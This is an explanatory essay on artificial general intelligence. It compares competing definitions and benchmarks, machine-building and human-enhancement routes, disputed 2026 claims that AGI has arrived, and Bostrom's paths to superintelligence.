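# Artificial General Intelligence and the Two Routes to It: Building Machines and Enhancing People

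## The goal and the two routes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches a human being across most or all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ on which human and which tasks. Several companies now say they aim to build AGI, and the ambition is usually to match everything the human intellect can do and then exceed it. The two broad proposals for reaching this goal are the machine route, which builds the intelligence in computers, and the enhancement route, which raises what human beings can do through drugs, training, genetics, implants or close work with machines.

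### Matching and exceeding

Machines have exceeded people at particular tasks for a long time. A narrow AI is a system whose competence stops at the edge of one well-defined job, such as playing chess or recognising speech, and within that job it may beat everybody alive. What it lacks is breadth. AGI adds the breadth: a single system that carries what it has learned from one field into another and copes with problems nobody prepared it for. Superintelligence adds height, and means an intellect far above the human level in nearly every field, whatever its material. (So a sufficiently enhanced person could in principle be one.)

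The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined these levels more precisely. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The first two levels are far apart. A machine could match the average person at everything and still be bad at physics, as most people are, so calling it "human-level" leaves open whether it could do original research.

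A mind might also outperform another merely by running faster. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) counted it only as "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce a single human insight.

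### What an IQ point measures

Research on human intelligence mostly reports its results in IQ points. A test maker gives the test to a large sample of people, sets the average score at 100, and scales the scores so that one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a score from the average) equals 15 points. A score of 115 puts a person above about 84% of people, and 130 above about 98%. The score expresses a rank rather than an amount of intelligence, so someone at 140 does not have 40% more intelligence than someone at 100. If everybody improved equally, the next test maker to draw a fresh sample would set the average back to 100.

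IQ ranks people against each other, so it also has an upper limit. On a normal curve, the top person out of eight billion would score about 195, and real tests stop well short of that. Above 195 there is nobody left to rank against, so an IQ of several thousand has no defined meaning, even for a superintelligence.

A machine's high score on a human IQ test also does not support the same conclusions that it would about a person. Many psychologists hold that a general factor, usually written *g*, lies behind performance on very different mental tests, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Chalmers notes that some researchers dispute this even for humans, and that a correlation found among humans need not hold in other kinds of system. For example, quick and accurate arithmetic is modest evidence of other abilities in a person, but not in a pocket calculator. A milder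 version of the problem occurs in people when practice improves the tested skill without improving other abilities.

### The machine route, from Turing to the name AGI

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer and replaced it with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room by teleprinter and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

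Turing also had a plan for building such a machine. He guessed that playing the game well would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. About sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, could fill that store in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain rather little mechanism, and then educating it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, then alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change to fix it.

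In 1950, Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is the goal of matching human intelligence. He raised the possibility of exceeding it in 1951, in a remark quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). He said that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and that even if people could keep it subservient by switching off the power, the species ought to feel greatly humbled.

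The field of artificial intelligence got its name and its programme from a funding proposal. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funding for ten men to spend two months on the project in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then "reserved for humans", and improve themselves. They thought the computers of the day might well be too small and slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was programmers' inability to make full use of them.

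Self-improvement was one of seven items in that proposal. The statistician I. J. Good made it central in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition both Vinge and Chalmers quote. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A machine that surpassed everyone only at designing machines would not meet his definition, though it might be enough to set off the explosion.

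Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought its designers would need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both. Researchers badly underestimated the difficulty, and confidence in the field collapsed in the early 1970s and again in the late 1980s. By the 1990s most of them worked on separate sub-problems with commercial uses, and many avoided speaking of human-level intelligence for fear of looking like dreamers.

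That left the original aim without its own name. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about war. He feared that if advanced AI came to run the whole process of military production, two roughly equal powers would each feel pressure to start building first. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced the term around 2002 and made it the usual name.

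### The enhancement route, from Ashby to Engelbart

The other route is almost as old. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued that engineers could amplify intelligence, just as they amplify physical power. He reasoned that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right element from a set of candidates, and that intelligence tests measure much the same ability. He also argued that power of selection can grow beyond its source, since genes build brains that end up better than the genes could have specified in detail.

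The weak point of Ashby's argument is its reliance on selection. For many hard problems nobody has a usable list of candidates, and drawing one up is most of the work. The argument also does not need a human. Ashby said that a sealed box which kept selecting correct answers to difficult problems would be showing the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence, and that description applies equally to an AI and to an aid for a person.

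In his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider looked forward to human brains and computers coupled so tightly that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He added that no such symbiosis existed yet. Two years later Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research programme with his report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. By augmentation he meant increasing people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, whether faster, better or in cases that had previously looked hopeless. He wanted a whole way of working in which concepts, notation, methods and electronic aids developed together, rather than a set of isolated clever tricks. His laboratory built a computer system for this purpose and was using it daily by the mid-1960s.

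Engelbart's standard is what a person can do with the tools available. Another standard is what the person can do without them. A scientist with a good search engine improves a great deal by Engelbart's standard and perhaps not at all by the other. Both count as enhancement in the literature, so a claim about "raising human intelligence" is hard to check unless the speaker specifies which one they mean. Neither Licklider nor Engelbart set out to alter the brain.

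### Vinge's four means, and the methods sorted

By 1993 both traditions were well established, and Vinge put them side by side in a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. He saw four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
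- Interfaces between people and computers might grow so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological science might improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge observed that people who talk about creating superhuman intelligence usually have an AI project in mind. He contrasted this with work on networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification (IA), and thought that most of the people doing this work didn't recognise it as such. In his view, every improvement in how people access or communicate information was already a small gain over natural intelligence. He suggested allowing teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments to find out whether a person could use a strong program to play better than the program could alone. He thought IA was probably the easier route, but he did not want AI research neglected because he expected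 advances in either to help the other.

Vinge's IA is a little narrower than the enhancement route because he focuses on networks and interfaces and sets biology aside. Chalmers gives a broader list that includes genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational ways of enhancing a brain, along with implants and increasingly sophisticated surroundings. A brain-computer interface is a device that links a brain to a computer to record from the brain, stimulate it, or both. Embryo selection means using polygenic scores to choose which embryo from in vitro fertilisation to implant. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain, copied from a scan in enough detail to behave as the original did.

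| Method | What it works on | What comes out | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, machine learning, artificial evolution | Software | A machine | Machine |
| Whole brain emulation | A scan of one person's brain | A human mind on a machine | Between the two |
| Drugs, training, education | A living brain | A person | Enhancement |
| Embryo selection, genetic engineering | The genes a child starts with | A person, a generation later | Enhancement |
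| Implants, brain-computer interfaces | The link between brain and computer | A person with a device | Enhancement |
| Close work with computers and networks | The tools and colleagues around a person | A person or group with tools | Enhancement |

Brain emulation doesn't fit neatly into either route, because it runs on a computer but copies the design of a human brain. If it worked, the result would match a human being and so count as AGI, yet its makers might have little idea why it was intelligent. Emulation could also match human intelligence without exceeding it. Chalmers points out that, beyond a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the emulation more intelligent. To get past the human level, someone would have to alter the copy, run it faster, or use it to learn how to build something else.

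### Different products, and two separate questions

An enhanced human is not literally an AGI, because a human is not a machine. Chalmers stipulates that people with implants, and even people whose minds extend into their technology, count as artificial. That suits his purpose of asking whether intelligence can build on itself wherever it starts. As a definition of AGI it would be far too broad, since a physicist with a laptop would already be partway to being one. Both routes aim at greater intellect, but their products differ in ways that matter in practice. Whoever has one AGI can run as many copies as the available computers allow, whereas enhancing a person produces only one enhanced person.

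Enhancement starts with people, who already match human intelligence, so it only has to show that it can exceed it. A drug that moves an average student slightly above average doesn't do this, because other people can already do as well. Chalmers defines the human level by current standards, so an enhanced person exceeds it only by surpassing the most intelligent people alive today. The machine route has to achieve both matching and exceeding from scratch, though not necessarily in that order, because a machine can be far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another.

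For either route, whether a method can work and how long it would take are separate questions. Whether it can work depends partly on the size of its effect, which may be real but much too small to reach the goal. Embryo selection might do exactly what its supporters hope, but the embryo would still need about two decades to grow up. Machines have no fixed delay of that kind, but an argument that they can reach the human level does not show when they will. When Chalmers argues that human-level AI will arrive "before long", he stipulates that the phrase means within centuries.

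## How AGI is defined and how one would know it had arrived

Definitions of AGI differ in which humans and tasks they use, and also in whether they measure what a system can already do or how quickly it learns something new. A system can therefore be AGI under one definition and well short of it under another, even when everyone agrees about what the system did. Estimates of how long AGI will take also depend on the definition used.

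### A score across every possible environment

Shane Legg, who helped establish the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the most general definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal version is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To make this exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward (a number between 0 and 1), and the agent responds with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns a reward differs between environments. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes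 its guess.

They then define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
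- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits about one millionth.
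- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the resulting score, summed over every environment in $E$.

The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests also reward people for finding the simplest pattern. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

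IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do badly on this measure. It earns a lot of reward in the chess environment, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight. Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. This ranking seems right for a measure of general intelligence.

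Nobody can compute the score. Finding $K$ for an environment means ruling out every shorter program that might describe it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can determine which ones will stop. A researcher can keep finding shorter descriptions but can't in general know that the latest one is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and say that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

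The weights are also open to dispute. Changing the programming language used to define $K$ shifts its value by at most a fixed number of bits, but a shift of 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expect the shift to be small for any reasonable choice of language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. Some weighting of this kind is needed to produce a single score.

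### Efficiency at learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to using performance as the measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can obtain almost any level of skill at a known task without intelligence, by building in the knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from its prior knowledge and experience, given how much the new tasks differ from those it has encountered.

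Legg and Hutter had raised the underlying disagreement by asking whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do much less, is as intelligent as an adult. The child would rate higher under Chollet's definition, and the adult would rate higher on a test of present skill.

Under Chollet's definition, a fair comparison between people and machines requires both to start from similar knowledge. He proposed tests that use no language or learned symbols and assume only what humans seem to have from birth, such as a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The ARC Prize foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, which are built on this idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

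Chollet also denied that human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest route. They navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He compared intelligence to physical fitness, which is real and fairly broad but doesn't enable anyone to live on Venus. In his view, generality is a matter of degree within some range of tasks, and the human range is the one people know how to measure.

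*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. What a machine can already do matters too. A machine that needed a million times more practice than a person, but could then do every human job, would not meet Chollet's definition, yet it would affect the world in much the same way as a machine that did.

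### Paid work and percentile ranks

The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition sets no requirement for how a system learns, but it does require autonomy, so a system that does excellent work only under constant supervision would not qualify.

Defining AGI by the work it can do ties the definition to something people can observe, but the definition then changes with the economy. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI has also used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, without specifying which humans or at what.

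*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid for classifying AI systems instead of a single threshold for AGI. One axis is breadth, narrow or general, and the other is performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an "Emerging" system as about as good as an unskilled human or slightly better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, the Go champion, is a narrow Virtuoso system. The general systems of around 2024 reached only the lowest level, Emerging.

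Percentiles make the performance axis fairly precise, at least in principle. The breadth axis is less precise, offering only a choice between "narrow" and "general" that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised as too blunt. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they replaced it with five degrees of breadth based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters.

### Ten abilities and an uneven profile

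*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of correlations between test results. The paper adapts ten of the theory's broad abilities for machines and gives each one 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

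| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

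Both models were OpenAI's, and the total more than doubled in two years. The percentages count credit on a list of tests, and the remaining tests may be harder than those already solved, so 57% does not mean "a little over halfway to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice.

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one has recently learned. Developers can work around this by giving the model a large amount of material at once or by letting it search a database. Both help with particular tasks, but the model still learns nothing lasting from its experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

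Researchers call this kind of uneven profile "jagged", and it is a problem for any definition that relies on a single score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets high scores hide a catastrophic weakness. The ordinary average of GPT-5's scores is 57%, but the geometric average, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is zero because one of the scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

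If a machine's abilities are jagged and improve at different rates, then by the time its weakest ability reaches the human level, its strongest will probably be far beyond it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks on arrival.

### What "everything the human intellect can do" leaves open

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, keeps the pair's old measure as a theoretical scale, with a hypothetical perfect agent called AIXI at the top. Because AIXI is a method of learning, the report says it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure, not with the trained model. For practical purposes, the report uses rougher definitions, in which AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks and artificial superintelligence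 (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them.

Comparing machines with the median person, rather than the best, makes AGI much easier to reach. The report equates its AGI with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, but that level refers to the median *skilled* adult. The two standards may be close for common abilities such as reading, but they are very far apart for translating Hungarian or proving theorems, which the median human can't do. A machine could exceed the median human at nearly every specialised task and still be worse at each one than anyone who does it for a living.

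No individual can do everything that humanity can, so Hendrycks and colleagues exclude what they call a "superhuman aggregate" of all educated people's knowledge. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to beat that kind of aggregate. As a minimum benchmark, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, and perhaps ten times faster. That standard is far above the median individual, and a machine that matched the best expert in every field would fall somewhere between the two.

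Early ideas of AGI included physical skills. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Newer definitions mostly omit physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the psychologist Kevin McGrew listed sixteen broad human abilities, and that the ten-ability scheme drops the six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and coordinated movement. This is reasonable if the definition is meant to cover only intellect, but AGI in this sense could arrive without any machine being able to work as a plumber.

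Learning on the job is harder to exclude from a definition of AGI, since most people would call it an intellectual ability. A new employee gradually learns which procedures matter and what went wrong last month. The ten-ability score requires this kind of learning directly, and Chollet's definition centres on something close to it. OpenAI's charter and the DeepMind definition require it only where the work or the tasks can't be done without it.

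The human standard also changes. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable with better tools and education. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To keep the standard fixed, their report compares AGI with today's individuals and gives its imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. Chalmers does the same for the enhancement route by using current standards, because people who were all enhanced together could never exceed a standard that rose with them.

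### One system under four definitions

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much depends on these choices.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the efficient acquisition of any human skill, and Astra has not yet been shown to meet that definition. ARC Prize tested Astra on unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. With software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. With ARC Prize's standard software, which let it carry forward only its own written notes, its best score was 62.7%. These results are impressive evidence of efficient learning in such games, but not of the ability to learn every skill, and ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software too.

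Astra more clearly falls short of AGI under a literal reading of OpenAI's charter, because much economically valuable work is physical and Astra has no body. If only work at a computer counts, the answer is uncertain. OpenAI's own results, as listed in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), include 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on a test of automation. These scores don't measure the share of the economy's work that Astra can do, and nobody has established that it outperforms people at most computer work without supervision.

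Of the definitions of AGI, Astra comes closest to meeting DeepMind's, which uses the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks as its standard. Most people can't program or do advanced mathematics, so a model that is good at both surpasses them on many tasks. But there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks, and a list with many small academic subjects could give a different result from one with many small everyday chores. Genewein and colleagues discuss hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts in their report, but still describe current models as "not yet general enough".

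Astra almost certainly falls short of the ten-ability definition, which requires full marks on every ability. This is a judgement, because the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Memory is probably the hardest requirement. Astra improved greatly with software that preserved its reasoning, but this looks more like one of the workarounds described above than lasting memory.

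So the answers for Astra range from "arguably yes" to "no" because the definitions differ, not because its abilities are in dispute. A system with a serious weakness can still meet a standard of *most* tasks, but not one of *all* abilities. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly applied several definitions to evidence from 2024 and 2025. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a performance-based definition supported the claim, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so his results still need independent checking, but the answers for Astra split in much the same way.

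### The claims that AGI has arrived

Several people declared AGI achieved well before Astra. *Well, That Happened Fast*, by the blogger Tree of Woe, quotes two declarations from early 2026. The investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that "AGI is here, now", arguing that AI agents working on long tasks were "functionally AGI". A comment article in *Nature* argued that machines were already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards, including Turing's own". Its starting point was a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Later that year, according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’* (2026), the investor Marc Andreessen said the leading models were "as smart as a person". His main evidence was that their answers were nearly always better than those of the experts he could consult. That is a high standard for answering questions, but it doesn't test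 much else.

After Astra's release, better-known people joined the dispute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society observed that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also warned against counting the achievements of different systems together. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify the result.

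ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI despite its near-perfect score, having said when it launched the test that a full score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

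The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. He said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, and called the announcement a takeover of a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus also pointed to a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The bet covers ten very different tasks, and the two men agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

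Forrester, a consultancy, thinks Marcus has made his standard for AGI stricter. Marcus co-authored the ten-ability definition, which asks for the abilities of a well-educated adult, but several tasks in his bet look closer to superintelligence. Forrester seems right about the bet, because its tasks include Nobel-calibre discoveries, which hardly any well-educated adults make. That doesn't support Huang's claim, though, since no one has shown that Astra meets the easier definition either.

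Further results have not settled the matter. On 27 November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* reported that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem open for 167 years. But it also said that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the output. If that description is accurate, AI has surpassed nearly every individual in mathematical achievement but still lacks the autonomy described in OpenAI's charter.

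Testers can also overrate or underrate a machine's intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. A machine may likewise pass a test by a shortcut, such as training on very similar questions. It may also fail for a reason that has little to do with intelligence, such as an unfamiliar format. A convincing demonstration would need many kinds of new tasks, stated human comparisons, and rules about tools and help, all settled before anyone sees the results.

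### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Some researchers think the difficulty of defining AGI is a reason to drop it as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of consensus, encourages bad science and presents choices about values as if they were purely technical. They want researchers to state specific goals and to accept that several may be worth pursuing.

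The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a more scientific objection in *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). She writes that people in AI commonly see intelligence as a general capacity to achieve goals, while many who study humans and animals see it as closely tied to a body and a particular way of life. If this second view is right, it may not make sense to try to increase intelligence as if it were a single quantity. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and says that human intelligence is highly specialised, so "general" is the wrong word for it.

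Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Chollet's position suggests that both are partly right. He agrees with LeCun that human abilities cover a small part of all conceivable tasks, and he calls aiming at universal intelligence "conceptually unsound". But he still considers human-like AI a sensible goal, because it specifies a range of tasks and a level of ability within that range. LeCun's argument therefore counts against an absolute notion of AGI, but much less against the human-relative definitions that most researchers use.

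Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the criticism that AGI is vaguely defined by listing what a system must do to qualify. The list addresses the ambiguity but doesn't settle disagreements over values, since someone who cares about physical care work can read all of it and still reject the definition. Aguilera Briones expects such disagreements to persist regardless of new evidence about machines. He wants institutions instead to state openly who chose a definition, who profits from it and who may revise it.

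Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed, but added that the term is more relevant to a company that needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's new statement of principles focuses more on the present than its charter did. Altman says his staff now tend to use "superintelligence" instead of "AGI", but defining that term requires the same choices about tasks, people and tools.

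## What theory says about brains and computers

Vinge argued, without relying on any experiment, that intelligence amplification was the easier route to superhuman intelligence because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in human beings. Enhancing a person starts with a mind that already talks, plans and learns, so it avoids the work of figuring out what people are and building all of that into a machine from nothing. He thought that even in 1993 a scientist with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

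The workstation example shows how easy the early gains are if the tools count as part of the person. It doesn't show how far the gains can go, which is the subject of the main reply to Vinge. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who works on the theory of AI risk, compared building AI and enhancing people to two ways of getting a jumbo jet. He expected it to be easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird or graft jet engines onto one. A bird already flies, but its parts work only within the narrow limits of its design. He thought the brain was similar. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and a small change in its chemistry can cause serious mental illness.

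Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the other half of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). A programmer can change any part of a program, test many versions and restore an earlier one if a change was a mistake. Surgeons can't alter a brain with that precision and repeatability, or return it to its earlier state if an operation goes wrong.

Vinge and his critics could both be right, because enhancement could produce slightly smarter people long before anyone builds a machine that far surpasses them. The way developers now build AI also weakens both arguments. They train neural networks on data without first working out what human intelligence is, so they have partly avoided the task that Vinge thought made AI so hard. But training produces billions of numerical settings that nobody fully understands, so a trained network is much harder to edit than the hand-written program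 that Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument brings to mind. Developers can still copy the network, retrain it and discard the failures, which preserves most of software's advantage over brains.

Enhancing people doesn't require a full theory of the brain either. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that billions of people already differ in ability, so researchers can look for the causes and copy them. It also argues that evolution left room for improvement. A brain that burned more energy might have been a serious handicap when food was scarce, but the extra energy would barely matter now, and people may value intelligence more than having the most descendants. This argument works better for people who are not yet born. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* notes that much of the variation in human ability arises in early brain development, which makes large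 improvements to an adult brain look difficult.

### Bostrom's five paths

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the options more systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014). This table shows the rough order his conclusions imply, though he didn't number the options himself. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on the book, summarises much of his reasoning.

| Path | In its favour | Against it | Bostrom's conclusion |
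|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Developers are free to use any design that works | Nobody knows which insights are missing | Plausibly reaches superintelligence first, but may arrive suddenly |
| Whole brain emulation | It needs no theory of intelligence, and the steps are fairly clear | Scanning and computing must improve a great deal | Likely to succeed after enough gradual progress |
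| Biological enhancement | Genetic methods might make the average person smarter than anyone who has ever lived | Each generation takes decades | Feasible but slow |
| Networks and organisations | Better communication and incentives already help groups | Improvement is gradual | Mostly helps people solve problems, including those on other paths |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They might provide perfect recall and fast arithmetic | Surgery is risky, eyes and hands already work well, and the rest of the brain limits the gain | Unlikely to produce superintelligence |

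The most ambitious biological method Bostrom discusses is iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would put embryos through many rounds of selection within one human generation, though the resulting children would still have to grow up.

Bostrom argued that the world will probably reach superintelligence because there are many paths to it. A reader in the *SRG 4* discussion objected that "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent", and I think the objection has some force for a few pairs of paths.

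Emulation and implants both depend on better ways of recording from brains, so failure to develop these would set back both. Most of the paths also eventually lead to machine superintelligence, because smarter people and better organisations would use their abilities partly to build better computers.

Another reader replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The logic is the same, but each round of genetic improvement takes about as long as raising a scientist, while a new AI system takes months or a few years. A third reader added that even a person far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. Good's definition requires surpassing everyone at everything, which is much harder for one person than for a machine with many copies.

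### Neurons and wires

Some of the case for machines rests on physical speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (most fire far less often), while an ordinary processor completes more than two billion clock cycles a second, about ten million times as many. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while wires and optical fibres carry them at roughly 200 million, more than a million times faster.

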